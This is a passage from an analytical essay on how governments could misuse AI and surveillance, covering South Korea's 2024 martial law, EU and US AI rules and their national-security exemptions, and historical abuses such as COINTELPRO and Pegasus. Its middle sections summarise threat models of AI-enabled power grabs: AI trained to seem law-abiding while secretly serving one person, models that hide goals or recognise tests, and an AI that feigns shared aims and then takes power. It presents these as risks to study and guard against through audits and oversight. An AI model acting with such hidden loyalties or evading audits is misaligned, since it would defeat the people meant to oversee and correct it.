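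Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said within days that he had received the order to remove lawmakers but had not passed it on, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). One of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak phoned him shortly before the vote and relayed the president's instruction to break down the door, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies in the National*. In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison, the shortest of five commanders' sentences reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

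Once the attempt had failed, everyone involved had a reason to say they had refused. The airspace delay is easier to believe, because Colonel Kim caused it while the president might still have won.

Observers disagree about how much the refusals mattered. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* describes the military's self-restraint as seemingly the only thing that stopped Yoon. The German research institute GIGA (2025) instead credits the opposition parties and civil society. It notes that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration*, gives weight to the legislature, doubters in the president's own party, hesitant officers and peaceful protest. The Constitutional Court found that the quick vote was possible only because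 the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

The court's account is the most convincing, because the crowd and the soldiers' reluctance worked together. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. An unarmed crowd can do this only if the soldiers are unwilling to hurt it, and Won reports that they fired no shots at citizens. Machines that followed orders regardless would not have been reluctant, and the crowd would have had much less power against them. An automated clearance desk might have let the helicopters through at the first request. Kwak also mentioned that whoever dragged the lawmakers out would later be held legally responsible, which is a motive no machine has.

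### A mandate for a tool that does almost anything

The design of older tools helped keep them to their authorised uses. A wiretap records calls and a speed camera photographs cars, so a ministry that wanted to do something else had to buy another tool. A general-purpose model can translate a foreign broadcast, plan a supply route or summarise a journalist's messages, depending on the instruction typed into it. A ministry can therefore expand its use of the model beyond the original purpose without a new contract, budget or team of engineers that might alert the legislature.

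Outsiders also lose a source of evidence. Beraja and colleagues could distinguish police purchases from hospital purchases because each body signed its own contracts. If both used one model under one government-wide contract, outsiders could not tell from the contract how each one used it.

Even the instructions may be hard to judge. Forethought points out that looking for a flaw in software is the first step towards either repairing or attacking it. Legal activities such as lobbying can help someone prepare a coup, and some harmful patterns appear only over many sessions. A mandate for a general model therefore has to specify purposes, data and users, because naming the tool, which was often enough for a wiretap, would rule out very little.

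### Three routes to seizing power

In the extreme case, those in power use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Forethought describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could do this. All three assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

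One route is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly put the leader's orders first, and then use those systems against the legislature. This works only if the machines can do the soldiers' jobs, the army deploys enough of them, and they obey illegal orders.

The army would not need to automate everything. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening, though a half-automated army would still contain many people who might intervene. The most doubtful premise is that military AI would obey illegal orders, since Forethought expects strong pressure to make it follow the law. But Forethought also fears that leaders will resist this, that designers will not specify what the AI should do when a leader's orders conflict with the law, and that a war will rush deployment. The wish for loyal forces is realistic.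 Yoon gave key security posts to alumni of his old high school, according to GIGA. His loyalists still had to get their subordinates to act, whereas a leader could install the same obedient software at every rank.

AI might also have a hidden loyalty. In Forethought's main example, the head of an AI company has its systems trained to seem law-abiding while secretly serving him. Those systems build the same loyalty into later generations, some of which eventually run military equipment. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can hide its goal until it has a chance to act on it. But in 2025, such deception was easy to discover, and inserting it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

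The scenario therefore assumes that AI has replaced those colleagues, and that the inspectors have weaker AI or less access than the person they are inspecting. Forethought concedes that detection will improve too, so this is the most speculative of the three routes. This route also makes governments likely victims, so a minister who fears that a supplier's model serves someone else has good reason to pay for independent audits.

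Exclusive access means that a few officials or executives have far better AI than anyone else. Without needing a robot army at the outset, they could use it to hack the army's systems, design weapons in secret or find the weak points in a constitution. They could also use it to build either kind of loyalty into other systems. Exclusive access depends on a large lead over rivals and on project rules that restrict everyone except the people at the top.

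Government testers in the United States already get access to some models before the public does, with safeguards reduced, but the access is not exclusive because the developers have the same models. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems that Abiri described is also evidence against a lasting lead. Forethought answers that the lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research, or if a government merged the competing projects into one. A government can choose to merge them, so a plan to centralise AI development deserves suspicion even when its stated purpose is safety.

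A large enough lead would also remove the penalty for misuse. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, and the ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. He faced a court because he lost, and if he had closed the Assembly and brought the judges under control, there might have been nobody to try him. For a holder with such a lead, the penalty C in the inequality B > pC + D is close to zero, so even certain exposure does not deter misuse. This applies only to uses that can decide who rules, and not, for example, to an official who looks up a reporter's phone records.

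Less dramatic abuses would be possible with much less capable AI. Forethought also describes a head of state who replaces civil servants with compliant AI, including in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. That would require only software that can do office work and a legislature that allows the change, not robots or superhuman strategy.

### A state that needs its citizens less

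Besides soldiers, rulers need people to run offices, keep the economy going and pay taxes, and those people can refuse. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that taxes on AI companies could free a government from depending on its citizens' taxes. It compares this to the resource curse, in which governments funded by natural resources rather than taxes become less accountable.

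Suppose taxes on wages and purchases supply 80% of the invented state's revenue. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay so much tax that wages and purchases supply only 20%, the same strike costs it 10%. The English Crown gave Parliament a veto because it needed money that others could refuse to provide. This government would have much less reason to make such a bargain with the public.

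The argument has gaps. AI companies earn their money from customers. As long as most of those customers are citizens or firms that sell to citizens, the government still loses revenue when the public is poor or on strike. The companies would also gain the leverage that taxpayers lost, though they might not use it to protect anyone else. And voters can remove a government wherever its revenue comes from, if elections still work.

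Economic dependence also restrains a government slowly. Yoon's martial law lasted six hours, too short for a tax boycott or a long strike to matter. Economic dependence is more relevant when a government erodes freedoms over several years. The argument is still mostly a forecast, though the fall in police hiring in Chinese prefectures is a small early sign that governments may need fewer people.

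### What could make misuse harder

Some features of AI favour restraint. A computer system can record every instruction and answer, whereas a clerk could open a neighbour's paper file and put it back without a trace. Such a record makes exposure more likely if someone outside the agency holds it.

Before the army deploys a model, an inspector can also give a copy thousands of imaginary illegal orders and count how many it carries out. Nobody can test a battalion this way to find out in advance which officers would refuse. The test is less reassuring if the model has a hidden loyalty and can recognise when it is being tested, so Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and the model's internals as well as its answers.

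Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders. On the night Yoon declared martial law, some officers refused their orders, others stalled and many obeyed. Thousands of copies of one model would behave much more alike. A model that reliably refused would be a stronger barrier than any army has been, but if it obeyed, nobody would be left to object.

It is hard to refuse illegal orders reliably because their illegality may be unclear at the time. At Cho's first hearing in November 2026, his lawyers said it had been hard for him to judge which parts of his orders were unlawful. The presiding judge asked why he thought citizens were blocking the doors, according to OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*. A model would have to draw conclusions from the same kind of evidence, and its commander might control which evidence it received. A government can also obtain a model that seldom refuses,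 as the Pentagon tried to do.

AI makes it easier to analyse large numbers of records, which helps inspectors as well as spies. Suppose the security service runs 100,000 searches a year and the inspector's staff can read 1,000 of them. If they choose at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of reading any particular improper search. A model could read all 100,000 and pass the suspicious ones to the staff. The inspector would need access to the complete logs and a model good enough to detect false justifications. Forethought therefore recommends giving legislatures and oversight bodies a share of the most capable systems.

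A government may also refrain from using a tool because it is too unreliable. Suppose 100 of the invented state's 10 million citizens are spies and a model classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 99 spies along with about 100,000 innocent people, so the list would be of little use for catching spies. But a ruler who wanted to frighten critics might not mind the errors, so unreliability is least likely to stop the worst governments from using a tool.

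Leaders may also fear the system itself. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with an AI that only pretended to share their aims, and then lose power to it. A leader who understood this danger might not use the system, though one about to lose office anyway would have less reason to hold back. The government would still need a limit on its power, because this fear lasts only until engineers persuade the leader that the system is safe to use.

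## Finding the exemptions governments write for themselves

Suppose the invented state passes a law that bars public authorities from using AI to search citizens' linked records without a judge's warrant. This rule binds the security service, but the drafters can release the service without changing the rule's wording. They can add an article exempting national security, define "search" as a query that contains a person's name, or let the minister waive the warrant for a year at a time. Even if they do none of this, the service's lawyers can adopt a secret reading of "warrant", and the service can buy similar records from a company.

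To find out whether such a law restrains the government, it helps to read the article on scope first, then the definitions, exceptions and waivers, and the main rule last. The text alone will not show how officials interpret the law or how easily they could repeal it.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, including many in policing and migration. But Article 2(3), according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

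The exclusion removes the bans along with the duties. An intelligence service could score citizens by their behaviour, or build a database of faces from the internet, without breaching the AI Act, although it might breach other laws. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a company that runs the system for the service. But the word "exclusively" limits it. If a security service lends its spy-finding model to the police for burglary cases, the Act applies to the burglary searches.

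Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines about 70 terms, including "deep fake" and "sandbox plan", but not "national security", which the Act exempts. The Act does cover law enforcement, which it defines to include preventing threats to public security. A planned bombing is a matter of both national security and law enforcement, so a government may avoid the Act's limits without changing any law if it gives the case to its security service instead of its police.

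### The exceptions for live face recognition

Article 5 forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as street cameras that compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. It makes exceptions where this is strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, or to find suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

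Other rules replace the ban in these cases. A country must first pass a law that allows such uses, and it may allow fewer uses than the Act does. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. Nobody may use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that harms a person.

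In a justified emergency, the police can start before they have registered the system or obtained approval, as long as they request approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results at once. If the police invented a bomb threat to identify the organisers of a six-hour march, and a judge refused the request the next morning, the march would already be over and the officers would know who the organisers were. The police would still have had to give a judge their reasons, whereas the Act would not require a security service covered by Article 2(3) to ask anyone.

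The definition of "real-time" narrows the ban further. It includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the ban does not apply if they film the march and run the faces through the system a day later. The Act treats this later identification as high-risk, which imposes duties but does not prohibit it. One reason for the distinction is that only a live system lets officers stop someone on the spot, but the delay makes little difference to a marcher who fears ending up in a police file.

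Other bans in Article 5 have similar gaps. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not protect a suspect in a police interview. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers predictions based "solely" on a person's profile or personality, so adding another kind of evidence may take a system outside the ban.

Outsiders get some information about live identification. The police must notify two authorities of every use, and those authorities report yearly to the European Commission, including how many requests judges decided and the results. The Commission then publishes reports based on the combined figures. These might show that judges approved every request in a year, but not whether the police had told the judges the truth.

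### What the AI Omnibus changed for public authorities

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties for policing, migration, public services and similar areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The amendment left Article 2(3) and the police exceptions unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the amendment to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital-rights and human-rights groups, calls it a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply.

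Public authorities must bring their older high-risk systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has modified them. This separate deadline was already in the original Act, and it is stricter than the rule for private companies, although it can look like a privilege. A private system that is on the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt indefinitely unless someone substantially modifies it.

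However, the omnibus increased the number of systems that count as old. If a police force starts using a high-risk system in November 2027, the system would have had to comply from the first day under the original dates. Now the force has until August 2030.

Developers can also decide that their own system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act's term for a developer, "provider", includes a public authority that builds a system for its own use, so a ministry can make this decision about its own tool. The Commission proposed to stop requiring these developers to register their systems. EDRi reports that the proposal failed, but that the public entry no longer has to give the developer's reasons or the countries where the system is on the market. The invented state's record-linking model would not qualify for this exemption, which does not cover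 systems that profile people.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

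Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence entirely. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the country's democratic institutions and processes.

This national security clause is wider than the EU's in one respect, because a system does not have to serve national security exclusively. But unlike the AI Act's exclusion, it covers only activities that respect democratic processes. If the invented state had joined the convention and used its model to find the opposition's donors, critics could argue that the search failed this condition and that the clause did not cover it. They would have trouble enforcing that argument, since the convention did not set up a court. European governments already have similar duties under the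 European Convention on Human Rights, which does have one.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In the United States, presidents have set many of the limits on national security uses of AI by memorandum. President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024. Its companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, infer someone's political identity from biometric data alone, make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

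Some of these prohibitions were weaker than they looked. An agency could defend tracking a protester by citing a second reason besides the protest, such as a trip abroad. Two others forbade agencies only from "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging ethnic and other groups, which was already illegal. The nuclear rule had no such qualifier, so anyone who learned of a breach could recognise it.

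The framework also listed high-impact uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect the person's liberty or job. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. Its chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguards would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That criterion is loose, but the officer could not waive the nine prohibitions, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

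Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids national security agencies to use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy law, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for this. In a fact sheet, the White House said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

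NSPM-11 is more specific about suppliers, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* trace these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is now in court.

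The government has good reason to prevent a company from switching off a system during a battle, but the same rule could stop a supplier from refusing an abusive domestic use. The memorandum does not settle whether a model's trained refusals count as preventing use. Much will depend on the contracts, and the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told Breaking Defense she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause".

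| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine listed uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards | Risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight for high-impact uses | Testing and security measures, with a more detailed policy to follow |
| What a waiver allows | Skipping a safeguard for up to a year, renewable | Keeping a supplier the agency would otherwise drop, for up to a year |
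| Who learns of waivers | Agency leaders and the national security adviser, with yearly totals for the public | Two presidential assistants |

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, criticises NSPM-11 for having no equivalent of the old framework. The repeal removed a set of specific instructions to agencies and the yearly public count of waivers. Some things on the old list are still illegal, since the Constitution protects protesters, for example.

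EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because the law protects non-citizens in the United States too. The memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution, which limits what they could do with the narrower wording. Still, an official who wanted to search a foreign student's records might cite that wording as a justification.

The White House gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a more detailed policy on AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. The budget office was to write the policy with the Committee on National Security Systems, which includes agencies the policy is meant to restrain. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National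 Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

Some experts view NSPM-11 more favourably. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points to its testing requirements, its ban on unlawful surveillance and the power to end contracts. Klare is right that NSPM-11 is more cautious than the administration's 2025 directives. But the 2024 framework already required testing, the surveillance ban largely repeats existing law, and the power to end contracts restrains suppliers, not agencies.

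*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees "more continuity than change", especially in the principle that human commanders are responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. His point about continuity is fair for the general principles, but the specific prohibitions and the public reporting were dropped.

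### Who decides what is lawful

Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, concludes that NSPM-11 leaves open whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as unlawful surveillance. In practice the executive decides first, through its own lawyers. The supplier has less say than before. Even before the memorandum, the Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

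A court can correct the government's lawyers only if someone brings a case. Like the June executive order, NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Someone under surveillance could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but would have to find out about the surveillance first.

The lawyers' interpretation may be secret. From 2006 a secret US court accepted the argument that a power to demand records "relevant" to an investigation covered the records of most Americans' phone calls. The statute was public, but people learned how the government interpreted it only after a leak in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise this mass collection of phone records.

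Nobody can find a secret interpretation by reading the law, but some laws leave more room for one. A law does so if it uses words that can be stretched, such as "relevant", or if it doesn't require the government to publish its legal opinions or show them to an inspector. Classified annexes pose the same problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether the one to NSPM-11 is stricter or looser than the public text.

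### Rules the executive can rewrite

NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months. Like an executive order, a memorandum lasts only as long as the president wants it to, so its list of prohibited uses is weak evidence of what a successor will accept. Nguyen wants Congress to put NSPM-11's main elements, including the surveillance ban, into law.

Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance, strategies and proposals, which governments can usually change more easily than statutes.

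The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons combine several of these devices. They are in a departmental directive, 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself. It requires one review before formal development of a weapon and another before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive either or both "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense's report on the 2023 revision. A provision recorded by AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the defence secretary to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

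Which systems need these reviews depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that there is no agreement on what the term means. If it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, it excludes a system that picks the targets and gives an officer five seconds to approve each one.

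CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more of that software under review. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Annual reviews make sense for such a fast-changing technology, but they also give the Pentagon regular chances to loosen its own definition.

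### Buying what an agency may not collect

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. Many phone apps gather similar data, and brokers sell it. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The agency said it had allowed staff to search the purchased locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

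Five searches are not many, which suggests that the agency's internal approval process had some effect. But the agency created that process and could relax it. A broker may remove names from the data, but this gives little protection, because a phone that spends its nights at one address and its days at a newspaper's office probably belongs to a particular reporter. A model could make the same kind of inference for every phone in the data.

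The verbs in a law often show whether it leaves an agency free to buy data. The agency's lawyers can argue that buying data is neither "collecting" nor "intercepting" it, but a limit on what the agency may "obtain" or "use" is harder to avoid. NSPM-11 bans only unlawful surveillance, so it does not stop an agency from buying data lawfully.

Defenders of such purchases can reply that it would be odd to let advertisers and foreign spies buy the data but not the country's own security service. But a security service, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. A legislature that takes the objection seriously could restrict all sales of the data, or require a warrant before an agency searches what it has bought.

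### The case for exemptions

Some exemptions exist because the rule-maker lacks the power to go further. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so EU legislators had a legal reason to exclude national security work from the AI Act in Article 2(3). But in 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. EU law applied in that case because the government had made telecoms companies hand over data. The AI Act may prevent a similar argument about AI companies, because its exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. The treaty does not stop a national parliament from regulating its own security service.

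The need for secrecy is another good reason for an exemption. If a security service had to describe its spy-finding model in a public register, foreign spies would learn which payments and journeys to avoid. That risk justifies hiding the details from the public, but not from a judge or an inspector with a security clearance. Some publication is also possible, as the 2024 framework allowed classified annexes but still required departments to publish the number of waivers.

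Defenders also argue that an exempt agency is still subject to law, because soldiers and spies have separate rules that suit their work better. This is reassuring only if those rules exist, bind the agency, and allow someone outside it to check whether it follows them.

Member states supervise their own security services, so the exclusion in Article 2(3) may leave one service under close inspection and another under very little. The US rules on autonomous weapons are public, but outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. NSPM-11 rescinded the old framework for AI use across US national security agencies 90 days before its replacement was due. Other laws and departmental policies still applied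 during those months, but the government-wide list of prohibited uses did not.

American foreign surveillance operates under separate legal regimes, and oversight can differ greatly between them. Section 702, a law on collecting foreigners' communications, comes up for renewal in Congress, and the public can read transparency reports and some court opinions about it. The Defense Department also collects foreign intelligence under Executive Order 12333. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that no judge supervises these programmes, no transparency reports cover them, and Congress rarely debates them. The government does not count some of them as "domestic" surveillance because they do not target US persons, a protected category, but they can still pick up Americans' messages with foreigners abroad.

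## Reading the record of surveillance tools used beyond their mandate

Governments' use of earlier tools is better evidence of how they will use a new one than the exemptions in their laws are. The fullest record comes from the United States, where in 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church examined four decades of domestic spying.

### What the Church Committee found

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes how agencies repeatedly started programmes with limited goals, such as identifying foreign spies, and then expanded them to cover lawful political activity.

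The CIA opened mail to look for spies. Between 1953 and 1973 it photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters, including one to Richard Nixon when he was a presidential candidate, and built an index of almost 1.5 million names. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more letters. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counts twelve mail-opening programmes at the two agencies, the longest of which lasted 26 years.

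The National Security Agency and its predecessors were supposed to collect foreign intelligence, but in Operation SHAMROCK, from 1947 to 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave them millions of private telegrams, including many that Americans had sent. Operation CHAOS began in 1967 as a CIA search for foreign influence on American protesters, although the law that created the CIA denied it any internal security role. By 1973 the CIA had indexed the names of some 300,000 people and opened files on about 7,200 Americans.

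The stated purpose of COINTELPRO, the FBI's counterintelligence programme, was to protect domestic security. It carried out more than 2,000 operations between 1956 and 1971 and went beyond collecting information. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. The FBI also mailed Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

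The Church Committee found that all six administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, permitted government agencies to handle political intelligence and sometimes encouraged it. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked the FBI to search its files for information on people working for his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater. This pattern is strong evidence that such tools can be misused without an unusually unscrupulous leader.

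CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they worried instead about its "flap potential", the trouble it would cause if it came out. That worry corresponds to pC in the inequality B > pC + D. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI signed a document for Nixon that correctly called mail opening illegal and falsely said it had stopped. Nixon approved its resumption and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening mail anyway.

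COINTELPRO came to light after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent copies to newspapers. Seymour Hersh exposed CHAOS in The New York Times in December 1974. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the Church Committee, according to the Wikipedia article of that name.

Few of the people responsible faced serious consequences. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, left within days of Hersh's article. The Justice Department decided in 1977 not to prosecute anyone for the CIA's mail opening. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, over illegal break-ins. A judge fined them, and President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year.

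The spying also did little for public safety. Government auditors estimated that only 1.3 per cent of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. An agency may therefore keep using a tool that does little for its official purpose.

### Powers that were broad from the start

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) let British public bodies watch people covertly. Its purpose was to fight terrorism and serious crime, according to The Independent's *Councils use Ripa spying powers to perform covert surveillance on the public*. But the Act allowed councils to use covert surveillance to prevent or detect any crime, which can include letting a dog foul the pavement, so they could go beyond that purpose without breaking the law.

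The campaign group Big Brother Watch used freedom-of-information requests to survey councils' use of surveillance. Its first survey found 8,575 operations by 372 councils in two years, more than eleven a day, according to Statewatch's *The Grim RIPA*. One was a test purchase of a puppy by Suffolk County Council, an example repeated in *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a review of British surveillance. Index on Censorship's *Newcastle ruled the worst council for surveillance* reports that just under 4.5 per cent of the operations led to a prosecution.

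A later survey, which Professional Security summarises, found 9,607 operations by 345 councils in three years. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers*, 26 councils had watched dog owners and seven had looked for breaches of the smoking ban. Other uses were easier to defend, such as Wolverhampton Council's investigation into the sale of dangerous toys.

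The councils were ridiculed, and Parliament made them get a magistrate's approval. IBTimes UK's *British local councils used Ripa to conduct mass surveillance on people* reports that a still later survey by the Liberal Democrats found 2,800 operations over about five years, or roughly 560 a year, compared with about 4,300 in the first survey. The surveys did not cover the same councils, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but the new rule probably had some effect. But in 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the official inspector, was still finding council policies that referred to urgency powers Parliament had abolished in 2012.

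American delayed-notice search warrants have a similar history. They let officers search a home secretly and tell the occupant afterwards, usually within 30 days. Congress put them into the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2005, FBI director Robert Mueller called them "an invaluable tool in the war on terror" and in fighting serious crime, according to Truthout.

Judges approved 3,970 delays in giving notice of a search in the year to September 2010, more than three times as many as in 2008, according to the civil-liberties group ACLU (2011). Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* reports that only 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013 concerned terrorism. By 2020 the courts were issuing close to 20,000 warrants a year. More than 70 per cent were for drug cases, and fewer than 250 terrorism investigations used them (Congressional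 Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*). In 2023 judges refused 73 of 16,987 requests, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

The statute never limited these warrants to terrorism, and Mueller also mentioned other serious crime. So the drug searches were legal, and they broke a public promise only if people understood the emphasis on terrorism as a promise. SHAMROCK is a much clearer case of a government failing to refrain.

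U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* explains that a 2005 law requires the courts to report figures on these warrants to Congress every year. Exposure was therefore almost certain even without a leak, but it carried almost no penalty, and the number of warrants rose about fivefold in the decade after 2010.

### A promise that the law contradicted

In 2020 Singapore asked residents to use TraceTogether, a system that recorded who had been near whom, so that officials could trace Covid-19 infections. Several ministers gave blanket assurances that the data would be used only for that purpose, according to an opposition politician's speech on the Workers' Party (2021) website.

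In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) confirmed that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day ministers said the police had used the data in one case, a murder investigation, the South China Morning Post reported.

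Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the project, told parliament that he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances. The government admitted its error three days later in the digital ministry's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021). In February parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder and terrorism, according to Mothership (2021).

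One murder inquiry is a small departure, and the new law reduced police access, though it still allowed more than ministers had promised. Nobody had to plan to break the promise, because an older law already overrode it. Anyone assessing a promise about an AI tool should therefore check the general powers of the police and security services as well as the rules for the tool itself.

### Spyware in Poland and Greece

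Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take complete control of a phone. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau acquired it under the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023. The party says the authorities used it lawfully to investigate crimes. In 2021 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Roman Giertych, a lawyer for the family of the opposition politician Donald Tusk. Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus* also lists the prosecutor Ewa Wrzosek and the politician Krzysztof Brejza among the victims. Brejza's phone was attacked during the 2019 election campaign, when his party was in opposition.

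A Polish parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus began in January 2024, soon after Tusk became prime minister. It concluded that buying the spyware and using it against the previous government's opponents were both illegal, according to UA.News' *Sejm commission approves report concluding Pegasus was illegal*. The system cost 33.4 million zlotys, some of it from a fund for victims of crime. Police had warned in 2017 that using it would break Polish law, according to TASR's *Komisia pre kauzu Pegasus podala 11 trestných oznámení*.

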